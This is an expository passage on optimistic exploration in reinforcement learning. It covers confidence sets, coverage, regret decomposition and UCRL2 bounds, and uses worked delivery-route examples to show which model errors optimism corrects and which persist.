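# Which model errors optimistic exploration corrects, and which it never finds

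## What are a confidence set and optimistic exploration?

Optimistic exploration is a rule for acting under uncertainty in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting reward. The learner keeps a confidence set, which is the set of models of the world that its data and assumptions still allow. It works out how much each plan would be worth under each model in the set, and follows the plan with the highest value found. It then adds the outcome to its data, removes models that fit the data badly, and chooses again. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Pike-Burke, 2020) traces the rule to the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses among a few options whose payoffs it does not know.

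### World models and the planners that search them

A world model predicts what will happen if the learner takes given actions. Engineers may write it by hand or train a neural network on recorded experience. A planner searches for the actions that score highest under the world model. In the self-driving system described in *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the planner predicts the consequences of many candidate manoeuvres at every control step. It looks for the action sequence with the best predicted return after subtracting a penalty for collision risk, carries out the first action, and starts over. Other systems search beforehand by training a controller on experience generated by the world model.

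A planner compares predictions, and predictions contain errors. Suppose ten routes each succeed exactly half the time, and the model estimates each route's success rate from ten recorded trips. Each estimate is correct on average, but the planner takes the route with the highest estimate, which will on average show about 7.4 successes in ten trips. Choosing the highest estimate favors overestimates, and the error tends to be larger when there are more candidates. According to Qu and colleagues, this problem is worst where training data are sparse. To improve on the driving in its data, a planner has to consider actions competent drivers seldom take, such as braking later or pulling out earlier, and the model's predictions are least reliable for those actions.

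Model exploitation happens when a planner chooses actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them. In a well-known case, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), a neural network was trained to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs, and a controller was then trained entirely inside the imitation. In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imitated monsters from firing and put out fireballs that were already forming. With the imitation's randomness at its lowest setting, the monsters did not fire at all. The controller survived an average of 2,086 time steps inside the model but 193 in the real game, where random play lasts 210. Increasing the randomness made the model harder to exploit, and at the best setting the controller lasted 1,092 steps in the real game. Newer systems have the same weakness. In *Reinforced Planning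 with Latent World Models* (2026), one of the world models for a robot arm picking up a cube predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitability by how a model ranks plans, so an error's size alone does not determine whether it is exploitable. A model is exploitable if, for some pair of plans, it ranks one strictly higher but the other is strictly better in reality. A model that overrated every route by ten points would not be exploitable, because its ranking would still be correct. But the paper also proves that if the planner may choose any plan, including one whose rule changes from step to step, every model whose ranking differs from reality's is exploitable, except in degenerate cases where all plans come out equal.

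### Value, regret and the confidence set

Reinforcement learning calls a complete plan, one that fixes an action for every situation that may arise, a policy, and writes it π. The value *V*(π, *M*) is the total reward to expect from following π if the model *M* were true. Write *M*⋆ for the true model and π⋆ for the policy that is best under it. If the learner follows policy πₜ on its *t*-th attempt, its regret after *n* attempts is

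Regret(*n*) = Σₜ [ *V*(π⋆, *M*⋆) − *V*(πₜ, *M*⋆) ], summed from *t* = 1 to *n*.

Regret is the total reward lost compared with always following the truly best plan. Both values in the bracket use the true model, so a learner cannot lower its regret by believing its plan is better than it is. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) explain in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that theorists want regret to grow more slowly than the number of attempts, *n*, so that the average loss per attempt goes to zero. If regret grows in proportion to *n*, the learner keeps losing reward at a steady rate indefinitely.

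The confidence set *C*ₜ holds the models that the learner still treats as possible at attempt *t*, given its data and assumptions. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) starts from the model with the smallest squared error on the data so far. The set contains every model whose predictions for that data stay within a fixed total distance of the best fit's predictions. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) uses a form that suits neural networks better. For each situation and action, the learned model gives a predicted next state μ and an uncertainty σ, and the set contains every model whose predictions lie within μ ± βσ everywhere, where β scales the width of the band. For a single option with a payoff that varies by chance, the set is an interval around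 the observed average. Its width shrinks like 1/√*n* after *n* trials, so halving the interval takes four times as many trials.

Coverage is the condition that the confidence set contains the true model, *M*⋆ ∈ *C*ₜ. Osband and Van Roy prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, their set satisfies this condition at all times simultaneously. The designer chooses δ, and a smaller δ requires a wider set. Their proof assumes realizability, which means that the true model belongs to the set *F* of models the learner can represent, *M*⋆ ∈ *F*. Misspecification means that no model in *F* is true.

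Coverage needs realizability, because the learner draws its confidence set from *F*. Realizability does not guarantee coverage, though. The true model may be in *F* but outside the confidence set, either because the designer made the set too narrow or because the data were unlucky. Much of the literature on learned world models assumes coverage directly, calling such a model "calibrated", and *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) describes the assumption as very common. Curi and colleagues also make it, but concede that neural networks do not in general satisfy it without some recalibration.

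Qu and colleagues also use the word "coverage", but for the situations and actions that the training data represent, as do Uehara and Sun (2021) in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*. That is called support here. A confidence set can have perfect coverage even when the data have poor support, provided the set is wide enough wherever the data are missing.

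### Three rules and two delivery routes

For example, suppose a delivery service can reach a customer by two routes. The service knows from long experience that route A has a success rate of 0.60. Route X is new, and its success rate could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.90 under the data and assumptions. The learner's best single estimate is 0.50. A successful delivery earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, so a route's value is its success rate.

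Three rules for choosing a plan differ only in how they score it. *M̂* is the best single estimate, and *C* is the confidence set.

| Rule | Score of plan π | Route A | Route X | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | *V*(π, *M̂*) | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Optimistic | highest *V*(π, *M*) over *M* in *C* | 0.60 | 0.90 | X |
| Pessimistic | lowest *V*(π, *M*) over *M* in *C* | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |

The greedy choice depends on where in the interval the best estimate lies. The greedy learner would choose X if the estimate were 0.65, but would face a tie if it were 0.60, the midpoint. The other two rules use only the ends of the interval. Some authors, including Curi and colleagues, define the greedy rule as maximising the average value over all the plausible models and treat acting on one best estimate as a variant. This makes little difference for the two routes, since it only replaces the estimate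 for X with an average rate.

The optimistic rule chooses the pair of plan and model (π, *M*) with the highest value among all plans and all models in *C*. This search is easy with two routes but hard with a plan of many steps, because the most favourable model may combine a lucky outcome at each step and may differ from plan to plan. Curi and colleagues make the search practical by giving the planner extra, imaginary controls. At each imagined step, the planner chooses both an ordinary action and where in the band μ ± βσ the next state will fall, so a standard planner can do the optimistic search. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) instead builds optimism into training by adding a term to the model's loss that pushes imagined transitions toward high reward. A weight balances this term against fit to the real data.

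It can make sense to send a parcel down route X, with an estimated success rate of 0.50, even when route A offers 0.60, because the estimate for X may be wrong and only trips on X can show it. Suppose X succeeds 80% of the time. Each delivery on A then loses 0.20 in expected reward, or 20 deliveries in a hundred. A greedy learner keeps choosing A, and since trips on A carry no information about X, its estimate for X stays at 0.50 indefinitely. Foster and Rakhlin give a similar example. One option always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. The learner tries each once, then always chooses the one with the higher average. With probability 1/4, the better option fails its only trial, so its average is zero and the learner never tries it again.

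The same thing happens with learned models of physical systems. Curi and colleagues had several learners try to swing a pendulum upright, with a reward only near the top and a penalty for effort. Once the penalty was high enough, the greedy learners left the pendulum hanging, while the optimistic one swung it up reliably.

Optimism can also lead to worse choices. If X succeeds only 40% of the time, each trip on it loses 0.20 on average compared with route A, and the optimistic learner keeps choosing X until its data bring the top of X's interval below 0.60. These losses are worthwhile only if later deliveries benefit from what the learner finds out. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied a case with no later deliveries, where the learner uses a fixed set of records to make one choice and gathers no more data. They wrote all three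 rules as one formula, which scores each option by its average plus α/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the option appears in the records. The rule is greedy when α is zero, optimistic when α is positive and pessimistic when α is negative.

None of the three did best on every problem. Optimism picks a good option and pessimism a bad one when the records contain many trials of bad options and hardly any of good ones. The result reverses when a good option is well tested and the bad ones are barely tested. With more than a few options, the second situation is more common, and Xiao and colleagues found pessimism the best of the three on most problems. So the argument for optimism depends on the learner being able to act again and use what it saw.

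Pessimism is also the natural choice where a bad trial does serious damage. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses the same μ ± βσ set to find policies that hold up in the worst case. If a failed trip on route X meant losing the van, most dispatchers would not choose it just because its success rate might be 0.90.

### Kinds of error

An error in the learner's best estimate is an overestimate if it makes a plan look better than it is, and an underestimate if it makes the plan look worse. If the confidence set still includes the true value, the learner has not ruled out the right answer, and the error is an admitted error. If the set excludes the true value, the error is a confident error. When the best estimate for X is 0.50 and the set runs from 0.30 to 0.90, the kind of error depends on X's true value.

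| True success rate of X | Direction of the error | Does the set include the truth? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | underestimate | yes | admitted |
| 0.40 | overestimate | yes | admitted |
| 0.95 | underestimate | no | confident |
| 0.20 | overestimate | no | confident |

Whether an error is admitted or confident depends on the width of the set as well as the size of the error. An estimate that is off by 0.30 is an admitted error if the set is wide enough to contain the truth, while one that is off by 0.05 is a confident error if the set is too narrow to contain it. A confident error does not always change the choice. If the true rate is 0.95, the learner has wrongly excluded the truth, but it still tries X because the top of its interval still beats route A. If the interval had run from 0.30 to 0.55, the optimistic rule would have chosen A.

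The direction of an error also depends on the plan. A world model that predicts a missed grasp will lift the cube overestimates the value of any plan that relies on sloppy grasping, but it may be accurate about a plan that grasps carefully. Some of its errors, such as those about the cube's colour, may not affect the predicted value of any plan.

The claim to be tested is that, when coverage holds, optimistic exploration finds and corrects every model error that could keep reducing the learner's reward. When coverage fails, some errors should go untested because the plans that would expose them never score highest. Others should appear in the data repeatedly without the learner being able to correct them.

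## How does optimism find and fix the errors its set admits?

The case for optimism rests on splitting the regret of a single attempt into two parts. Let πₜ be the plan that the optimistic rule chooses at attempt *t*, and let *M̃*ₜ be the model in the confidence set that makes this plan look best. Call *V*(πₜ, *M̃*ₜ) the optimistic value. Osband and Van Roy add and subtract this value to get

*V*(π⋆, *M*⋆) − *V*(πₜ, *M*⋆) = [ *V*(π⋆, *M*⋆) − *V*(πₜ, *M̃*ₜ) ] + [ *V*(πₜ, *M̃*ₜ) − *V*(πₜ, *M*⋆) ].

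The first bracket is the true best value minus the optimistic value. If it is positive, it is the optimism shortfall, the amount by which even the most favourable model in the set underestimates what the learner could attain. The second bracket is the overestimate of the chosen plan, which is its optimistic value minus what it actually earns on average.

Under coverage, the set contains *M*⋆, so the pairs the learner compares include the true model with its best plan. The highest value the learner finds is therefore at least the value of that pair. This makes the first bracket, the shortfall, zero or negative, so the regret is at most the overestimate.

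In the delivery example, suppose route X truly succeeds 40% of the time and its interval runs from 0.30 to 0.90. A trip on X has a regret of 0.20 compared with route A. The first bracket is 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30 and the second is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Suppose instead that X truly succeeds 95% of the time but its interval runs only from 0.30 to 0.55. The learner takes route A and gets the 0.60 it expects, so the data show no sign of error, and the whole regret of 0.35 is shortfall. The learner has settled on a decoy, a wrong model whose optimal action yields exactly what the model predicts.

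Posterior sampling is another way to deal with the first bracket. The learner assigns a probability to every possible model and updates the probabilities as data arrive. Before each attempt, it draws one model at random from these probabilities and follows the best plan for that model. Given the data, the sampled model and the true one have the same distribution, so the first bracket averages to zero. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) uses this fact to prove that, in worlds with finitely many states, the regret of posterior sampling grows at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds on average over worlds drawn from the learner's initial probabilities, so it depends on those probabilities being right, much as optimism depends on coverage.

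### Prediction errors along the learner's path

The overestimate that remains comes entirely from places the learner visits. To see why, compare the plan's value under *M̃*ₜ and under *M*⋆ one step at a time. At the first step, the optimistic model may be wrong about the reward. It may also be wrong about the chance of reaching each next state, where a state is a situation the learner can tell apart from others. That second error matters in proportion to how much the model values the states concerned. Whatever difference is left lies in the steps that follow, averaged over the states that the real world produces. Repeating the comparison to the end of the plan gives

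*V*(πₜ, *M̃*ₜ) − *V*(πₜ, *M*⋆) = average over real journeys under πₜ of Σₕ (reward error + next-state error at step *h*).

Suppose a delivery route crosses a bridge and then a market, and a delivery succeeds only if the van gets through both. The optimistic model puts the chance of getting through each at 90%, but the true chances are 60% for the bridge and 50% for the market. The predicted success rate is 0.81 and the true one is 0.30, so the overestimate is 0.51. The bridge contributes 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, its error times the model's value for reaching the market. The market contributes 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, the true chance of reaching it times its error. These add up to the full 0.51, and errors about streets the route does not use add nothing.

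Under coverage, then, an attempt can have positive expected regret only if the optimistic model is wrong about steps the plan reaches. The learner records what happens at those steps, so it collects data on the errors that caused its losses. If the plan reaches a badly predicted step only one time in a hundred, the learner collects that data slowly, but the step also adds little to its average loss per attempt.

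Neu and Pike-Burke show that, in a world with finitely many states, choosing the best plan and model together is equivalent to planning with the best estimate and adding a bonus at each step. The bonus is the largest rise in the next state's expected value that any probabilities in the set would allow. Under coverage, the regret is at most the sum of these bonuses and matching allowances for a fall in value, plus a term for luck. The bonuses and allowances are counted only at the steps the learner took.

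All this assumes that the learner sees the results of its actions. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, cite partial monitoring as a well-known setting where optimism fails. A learner in that setting may not observe the reward even for the action it has just taken, so its data may not show that a plan earned less than predicted.

### UCRL2 and the square root of time

The regret stays small in the long run only if the errors shrink fast enough. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) proves that they do for the UCRL2 algorithm. UCRL2 runs without resets in a world with *S* states and *A* actions, where each reward lies between 0 and 1. It is given the states and actions but must learn what the actions do.

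UCRL2 counts how many times it has taken each action in each state. If that count is *N* at step *t*, the confidence set allows average rewards within √(7 log(2*SAt*/δ) / 2*N*) of the observed average. It also allows next-state probabilities whose total distance from the observed frequencies is at most √(14 *S* log(2*At*/δ) / *N*). To find a favourable model, UCRL2 moves as much probability as the set allows onto the most valuable next state and takes it from the least valuable ones. It follows the resulting plan until it has taken some action in some state as many times under that plan as it had before the plan began. Then it recomputes the set and the plan. With ten states and two actions, it makes at most 372 plans in the first million steps.

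Both widths shrink like 1/√*N*, which is where the square root of time comes from. If the error on the *n*-th try of an action in a given state is at most *c*/√*n*, the errors over *N* tries add up to less than 2*c*√*N*. The total over all states and actions is greatest when the learner divides its *T* steps evenly among the *SA* combinations, which gives 2*c*√(*SAT*). Because UCRL2 keeps each plan for a while instead of updating after every step, its factor is √2 + 1, or about 2.4, rather than 2.

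An error about the next state can cost more than an error about a reward, because a bad state may take time to leave. Jaksch and colleagues limit this cost with the diameter *D*. For any two states, some plan gets from one to the other in at most *D* steps on average. Since each step earns at most 1, being in a good state instead of a bad one is worth at most *D*. Under coverage, the same limit applies to the values in the optimistic model, because the learner is free to imagine the true connections between states. Multiplying the sum of the errors by this limit leads to the main result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after *T* steps is at most

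34 · *D* · *S* · √(*A* · *T* · log(*T*/δ)).

The average loss per step therefore goes to zero. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that if the best plan earns at least a fixed amount more per step than any worse plan, the expected regret grows only with the logarithm of *T*. But for any algorithm, there are worlds where the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(*DSAT*), so no method can avoid square-root growth in the worst case.

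The result is an upper bound on the loss and a poor estimate of the actual loss. With ten states, two actions, a diameter of ten and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step only after about 64 billion steps. Some of that number comes from loose analysis. In the version of the problem that resets after every *H* steps, the rate that Neu and Pike-Burke list for UCRL2 is worse than the best possible by a factor of √(*SH*), where *S* is the number of states.

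Counting visits doesn't help when the world has so many states that the learner rarely sees the same one twice. Osband and Van Roy replace the count with the eluder dimension, the length of the longest sequence of situation-action pairs in which no outcome can be predicted to a given precision from the earlier ones. If the situations are unrelated, it can be as large as the number of situation-action pairs. If the outcomes are a linear function of known features, it is roughly the number of unknown coefficients. They prove that, at the points the learner visits, the set can be wider than ε at most (4β/ε² + τ) · *d* times, where *d* is the eluder dimension, β is the squared radius of the set and τ is the number of steps in an attempt. The learner therefore encounters large errors only a limited number of times, and fewer when one observation is informative about many others. Osband and Van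 Roy warn that some families of models are quick to learn from given examples but can take arbitrarily long to learn to control.

### When coverage fails by chance

UCRL2 can represent every model with the right states and actions, so realizability holds by construction, and its set can exclude the true model only if the data are unlucky. Jaksch and colleagues show that the chance of this at step *t* is at most δ/(15*t*⁶). Summing this bound over all steps gives a chance of less than 0.07δ that the set ever excludes the true model.

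The regret proof for UCRL2 assumes the greatest possible loss, one unit per step, for as long as the learner keeps a plan it made without coverage, so it does not need to show that the learner behaves sensibly after a failure. The rule for recomputing limits a plan made at step *t* to about *t* steps, so the loss from that plan is at most *t*. The total loss from failures in the first *T*^¼ steps is then at most √*T*, and the chance of any failure between then and step *T* is less than δ/(12*T*^(5/4)). In a run of a million steps, this allows for failures at any of the first 31 steps, with a total loss of at most 1,000.

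This accounting works because the failures are rare. If the learner could not represent the true model, the set would exclude it at every step, and the same method would give a regret bound that grows in proportion to *T*, which is no guarantee.

### Routes A and X with real trips

Now suppose that the delivery service starts with no records of route X and no assumptions about it. After *n* trips, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives an interval that has at least a 95% probability of containing the true success rate. The interval is the observed rate plus or minus √(ln 40 / (2*n*)), or about 1.36/√*n*. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the observed rate always equals the true one.

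If X truly succeeds 30% of the time, the service keeps using it until 0.30 + 1.36/√*n* falls below 0.60, the known rate of route A, which takes 21 trips. Each trip loses 0.30 of a delivery on average, so the service loses about six deliveries before it gives up on X for good.

If X succeeds 80% of the time, the optimistic rule chooses it on every trip. After 47 trips, the bottom of the interval rises above 0.60, which establishes that X is better than route A. By then, the service has completed about nine more deliveries than it would have on route A.

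Routes only slightly worse than A take much longer to exclude.

| True success rate of X | Trips before the service excludes X | Deliveries lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 21 | 6 |
| 0.40 | 47 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 185 | 18 |
| 0.55 | 738 | 37 |
| 0.59 | 18,445 | 184 |

The total loss is about 1.84 divided by the difference between the two routes, provided the service makes enough deliveries to exclude X. If it makes only 1,000, the loss is largest when X is about 0.043 worse than A, and the service then loses 43 deliveries. If the difference were larger, the service would exclude X sooner, and if it were smaller, each trip on X would lose less. With 4,000 deliveries, the largest loss is 86, so four times as many deliveries only double the loss, in line with the square-root law.

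Observed rates fluctuate, but optimism tolerates a fair amount of bad luck. If X truly succeeds 80% of the time, the quickest way for the service to abandon it by mistake is for its first six trips all to fail, which has a probability of about 1 in 16,000. The greedy learner in Foster and Rakhlin's example gave up on the better option after a single failure.

The 95% figure applies to one interval at a fixed number of trips. Checking after every trip creates more chances for an interval to miss the true success rate. UCRL2 uses wider intervals to allow for this, but with its formula for rewards, excluding the route that succeeds 30% of the time would take about 400 trips instead of 21.

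### Optimism that no evidence can refute

Even with coverage, an optimistic learner can get stuck if nothing limits the reward it assumes. *Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty Should be Refutable* (Ortner, 2008) gives an example with two states. The learner starts in one state, where it has two actions with different rewards, neither of which leads to the other state. Without this information, and having never visited the other state, the learner assumes it would earn the maximum reward there forever.

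The learner cannot distinguish a tiny chance of reaching the other state from no chance, however many times an action fails to get there. If it maximizes only its long-run average reward, a tiny chance is enough to keep it trying. Under a model with that chance, it eventually crosses and collects the maximum reward from then on, so the time spent trying does not affect the average. It therefore chooses whichever action might work under that model, even if the other action gives more reward. The true model, in which crossing is impossible, stays in the confidence set throughout.

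In the regret split, the error about the next state shrinks with every failed try, but it is multiplied by an imagined gain that has no limit. The proof for UCRL2 assumes a finite diameter *D*, which caps the gain at *D*. Ortner's world has no finite diameter, because no plan leads from the first state to the second.

A time limit also solves the problem. Suppose a driver has 100 delivery slots each day and can spend a slot trying a locked gate. Every delivery beyond the gate would succeed, so getting through early in the day would gain about 40 deliveries compared with route A. A failed try loses 0.60 of a delivery. An optimistic driver therefore keeps trying as long as the chance of the gate opening might be more than about 1.5%. After some 200 failures, the 95% upper limit on that chance drops below 1.5%, and the driver gives up. If the day never ended, no number of failures would be enough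 to make the driver stop. Ortner describes a similar calculation for learners that count later rewards for less than earlier ones.

Ortner connects the example to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science progresses through hypotheses that evidence can refute. Evidence can normally refute an optimistic model too. If the chosen plan earns what the model predicts, the learner is already doing at least as well as the true best plan. If it earns less, the data begin to count against the model. In the two-state world, however, the learner can do badly forever without the data ruling out its optimistic model. Ortner finds no general rule for when such a learner should stop, because a real crossing might also be arbitrarily unlikely, and the learner may give up "one step too early".

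### What stays wrong under coverage

Even when optimism works, it leaves parts of the model inaccurate. When the service abandons route X, which succeeds 30% of the time, its interval for X runs from just above 0% to just below 60%. The service will never learn whether X succeeds 5% or 55% of the time, and it has no need to while route A is open. The same applies to longer plans. *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* (Dann, Marinov and colleagues, 2021) proves tighter limits on regret by using the fact that a learner does not have to learn the best behaviour in states that an optimal policy never reaches.

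This kind of ignorance is harmless when the options are unrelated, but it can greatly reduce the learner's total payoff when a bad option is informative about good ones. Lattimore and Szepesvári show this with a linear bandit. In their example, each action's average payoff is a weighted sum of two unknown numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, and the learner sees that payoff plus random noise. The true values are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. The constant α sets the width of the confidence set, and ε is a small number.

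| Action | Average payoff | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Best | θ₁ | 1 |
| Rival | (1 − ε)θ₁ + 8αεθ₂ | 1 − ε |
| Informative | θ₂ | 0 |

The rival would beat the best action if θ₂ were greater than θ₁/(8α). The informative action measures θ₂ directly, but it earns 0 while the best action earns 1. An optimistic learner stops using the informative action once the top of that action's confidence interval falls below 1. Over *n* rounds, this takes at most about 4α log *n* plays, after which the learner still knows θ₂ only to within about 0.5. That is precise enough to show that the informative action is inferior, but not to tell whether the rival is better, which depends on whether θ₂ is above 1/16 if α is 2.

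The learner then has to settle the question by playing the rival, whose payoff differs from the best action's by only ε. This takes on the order of log *n*/ε² plays, each adding ε to the regret, so the regret grows like log *n*/ε. A better strategy would keep using the informative action for about 128α² log *n* plays, or 512 log *n* when α is 2. Each of these plays adds 1 to the regret, so the total does not depend on ε. As ε gets smaller, the optimistic learner's regret becomes arbitrarily many times larger than the better strategy's.

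The confidence set in this example contains the truth with high probability, and the learner can still end up choosing the best action nearly all the time. Lattimore and Szepesvári also say that optimism is close to optimal in the worst case over all problems, so their result does not conflict with the guarantee for UCRL2. They object that an optimistic learner tries an action only for the reward it might bring, so it has no way to value an action that is known to be bad but would help it choose between two others.

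Coverage, together with a limit on imagined gains, guarantees that the learner's average loss goes to zero, but not that its model is accurate everywhere. If route A closed, the service would have to decide whether to use route X knowing little more than that it succeeds less than 60% of the time.

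## Which errors does optimism leave in place?

An optimistic learner collects data on a plan only while some model in its confidence set ranks that plan above every alternative. Whether it finds an error depends on the upper end of the plan's confidence interval and on how good the best alternative looks. For example, if the learner knows that route A succeeds 60% of the time, it can miss a moderate error about route X forever but can find a larger one within 20 trips.

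### Route X under three confidence sets

Suppose X succeeds 80% of the time but the set allows only 30% to 50%, perhaps because the service's records date from roadworks that have since ended. This is a confident underestimate. The service always takes route A, so it sees nothing that contradicts the set and loses 200 deliveries per 1,000 trips for as long as it operates.

Now suppose that X truly succeeds 30% of the time but the set runs from 0.70 to 0.85, a confident overestimate. The service sends its vans down X, expecting 17 successes in 20 trips, and gets about six. Even at 0.70, the lowest rate in the set, the chance of six or fewer successes is about 1 in 3,800, so the trips are strong evidence against every model in the set.

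If the learner can reopen its set, it can switch to the interval that the 20 trips support, which runs from 0 to just above 0.60. One more trip at the same success rate brings the upper end below 0.60, and the service returns to route A after losing about six deliveries. But if the learner's assumptions rule out any rate below 0.70, it can only keep the nearest allowed value, 0.70, which still beats route A. The service then keeps using X and loses 300 deliveries per 1,000, more than it would lose by ignoring a good route, even though its own records show the problem. This can continue indefinitely when the learner's assumptions exclude the true model.

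*Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) bases a general proof on this kind of contradiction. The proof concerns an optimistic learner whose intervals shrink as trials accumulate, and an option that is worse than the best by Δ. If the learner chooses that option more than roughly (log *T*)/Δ² times in *T* rounds, at least one of its intervals must have excluded the true value.

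Finally, suppose that X's true success rate is 0.30, the best estimate is 0.40, and the set runs from 0.10 to 0.50. This is an admitted overestimate. The service never tries X, so the uncertainty remains, but it does no harm under the present goal and conditions. If the service learned that route A's rate had dropped to 0.45, X would have the higher optimistic score and the vans would start testing it. The error would also matter if trips on X revealed something about other routes, as with Lattimore and Szepesvári's informative action.

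| True rate of X | Set for X | Kind of error | Does the service try X? | Deliveries lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.50 | confident underestimate | no | 200 per 1,000 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 to 0.85 | confident overestimate | yes | about 6 in total if it can reopen the set, 300 per 1,000 if it cannot |
| 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | admitted overestimate | no | none |

Optimism corrects some confident errors and leaves some admitted ones in place. The learner visits a confident overestimate if it makes a plan look better than its rivals, and it leaves an admitted error alone if the whole interval lies below the best alternative. A confident overestimate can go unvisited for the same reason. For example, if X truly succeeded 5% of the time and the set ran from 0.20 to 0.50, all below the best alternative, the service would stay wrong about X forever without losing anything.

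### Why underestimates outlast overestimates

Trying an option that looks better than it is helps a learner correct the overestimate, but underestimates can persist because the learner tries those options less often. Psychologists and economists who study this asymmetry in people call it the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the effect occurs even if the learner only samples an option less after a bad start, without avoiding it altogether.

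In Denrell's example, an option's payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.14, and about 59% of learners end with an average below zero, even though they average their data correctly. If the first two samples average 1, ten more are expected to pull the overall average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, one more is expected to raise it only to −2/3. A learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule is correct on average, but Denrell proves that, with normally distributed payoffs and prior beliefs, more than half of such learners still end with estimates below the prior average.

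*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves a similar result for many standard bandit algorithms. Lucky early averages fall back toward the truth, while unlucky ones stay low. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) points out that this analysis covers only an option and a time fixed in advance. Stopping data collection when an option looks good, or reporting on whichever option looks best, biases the average upward, so the net bias can be positive or negative. Both results are consistent with planning, where the plan that currently scores highest tends to be overrated, like the route with 7.4 recorded successes in ten trips, and abandoned plans tend to be underrated.

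Optimism leaves the asymmetry in place but makes the learner slower to abandon an option, because the top of the interval, not just the best estimate, has to fall below 0.60.

### When the data cannot refute a wrong model

The ignored good route is an example of a more general kind of stability. The proof below is original and uses only the definitions already given.

Let π be the plan the optimistic learner is following and *M̃* the model in its set that gives π the highest value. If π produces outcomes with exactly the probabilities that *M̃* predicts, every observation is as likely under *M̃* as under the true model *M*⋆, so the learner cannot tell the two apart by collecting more data under π. As long as the learner only removes models from its set, no other plan's optimistic value can rise, so the learner never has a reason to change its plan.

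If coverage holds, this does no harm, because

*V*(π, *M*⋆) = *V*(π, *M̃*) ≥ *V*(π⋆, *M*⋆) ≥ *V*(π, *M*⋆).

The equality holds because the plan yields what its model predicts. Coverage guarantees the first inequality, as in the regret split, and the second holds because π⋆ is the best plan in the true world. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its values are equal and π is optimal, even if *M̃* is wrong about everything that π never reaches.

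The first inequality can fail without coverage. It fails for the ignored good route because 0.60 is less than 0.80, so the whole loss of 0.20 is shortfall.

The same reasoning limits which errors can cause this kind of loss. If π is stable but not optimal, then for every model *M* in the set,

*V*(π⋆, *M*) ≤ *V*(π, *M̃*) = *V*(π, *M*⋆) < *V*(π⋆, *M*⋆).

Every model in the set therefore undervalues the truly best plan. A loss can continue without showing up in the data only if the models confidently underestimate that plan, whatever errors they make about other plans. The overrated route with a true rate of 0.30 involves no such underestimate, and its loss shows up in the data on every trip.

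A similar result holds in Bayesian optimization, the search for the best setting of some expensive process using a statistical model. In *HapBO*, Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026) let an expert or a language model state in advance which settings look promising. Their method multiplies each setting's score by a factor between 0.1 and 1 according to that belief. For one standard scoring rule with noise-free measurements, they prove that the usual bound on regret grows by at most a factor of 1/(1 − αβ), where α is the trust placed in the belief, at most 0.9, and β is how far the belief's rating of the best setting falls below the top rating. If the belief gives the best setting the top rating, the bound does not change, however wrong the belief is elsewhere. If it gives that setting the lowest rating, the bound grows by a factor of at most 10, because a setting whose score is cut to a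 tenth can still be chosen eventually.

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proves a version of the stability argument for a finite list of possible deterministic worlds. The learner picks the world with the highest achievable reward, follows the best plan for it, and drops it only when an observation contradicts it. Each contradiction removes at least one world from the list, so contradictions must eventually stop. From then on, the learner acts optimally if the true world was on the list.

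With ten possible deterministic worlds and rewards between 0 and 1 that lose a tenth of their weight with each step of delay, the learner is guaranteed to fall short of optimal by more than 1% of the maximum value on at most about 460 steps. In worlds with randomness, the learner drops a model once the data are much less likely under it than under the best-fitting one, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. "Optimal" here means the best that is still possible from the learner's current position, so if an early experiment has destroyed the van, waiting at the depot may count as optimal.

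A learner can get stuck even if it considers the true world, because it may give that world too little weight to affect its choices. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives an example using AIXI, a theoretical agent that averages over all computable worlds and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. In the example, AIXI's prior puts high probability on a world where any departure from some chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. Until the first departure, that world behaves exactly like the average of all the others, so following the policy never changes AIXI's belief in it. AIXI therefore keeps following the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. An optimistic learner with the same list of worlds would ignore the weights and depart from the policy, and it would receive zero reward forever if the punishment were real.

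### The same problem in control theory

According to *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020), Borkar and Varaiya analysed this kind of stability in 1979, decades before the modern work on bandits. They studied controllers that repeatedly fit a model to their data and then act as if the best fit were true.

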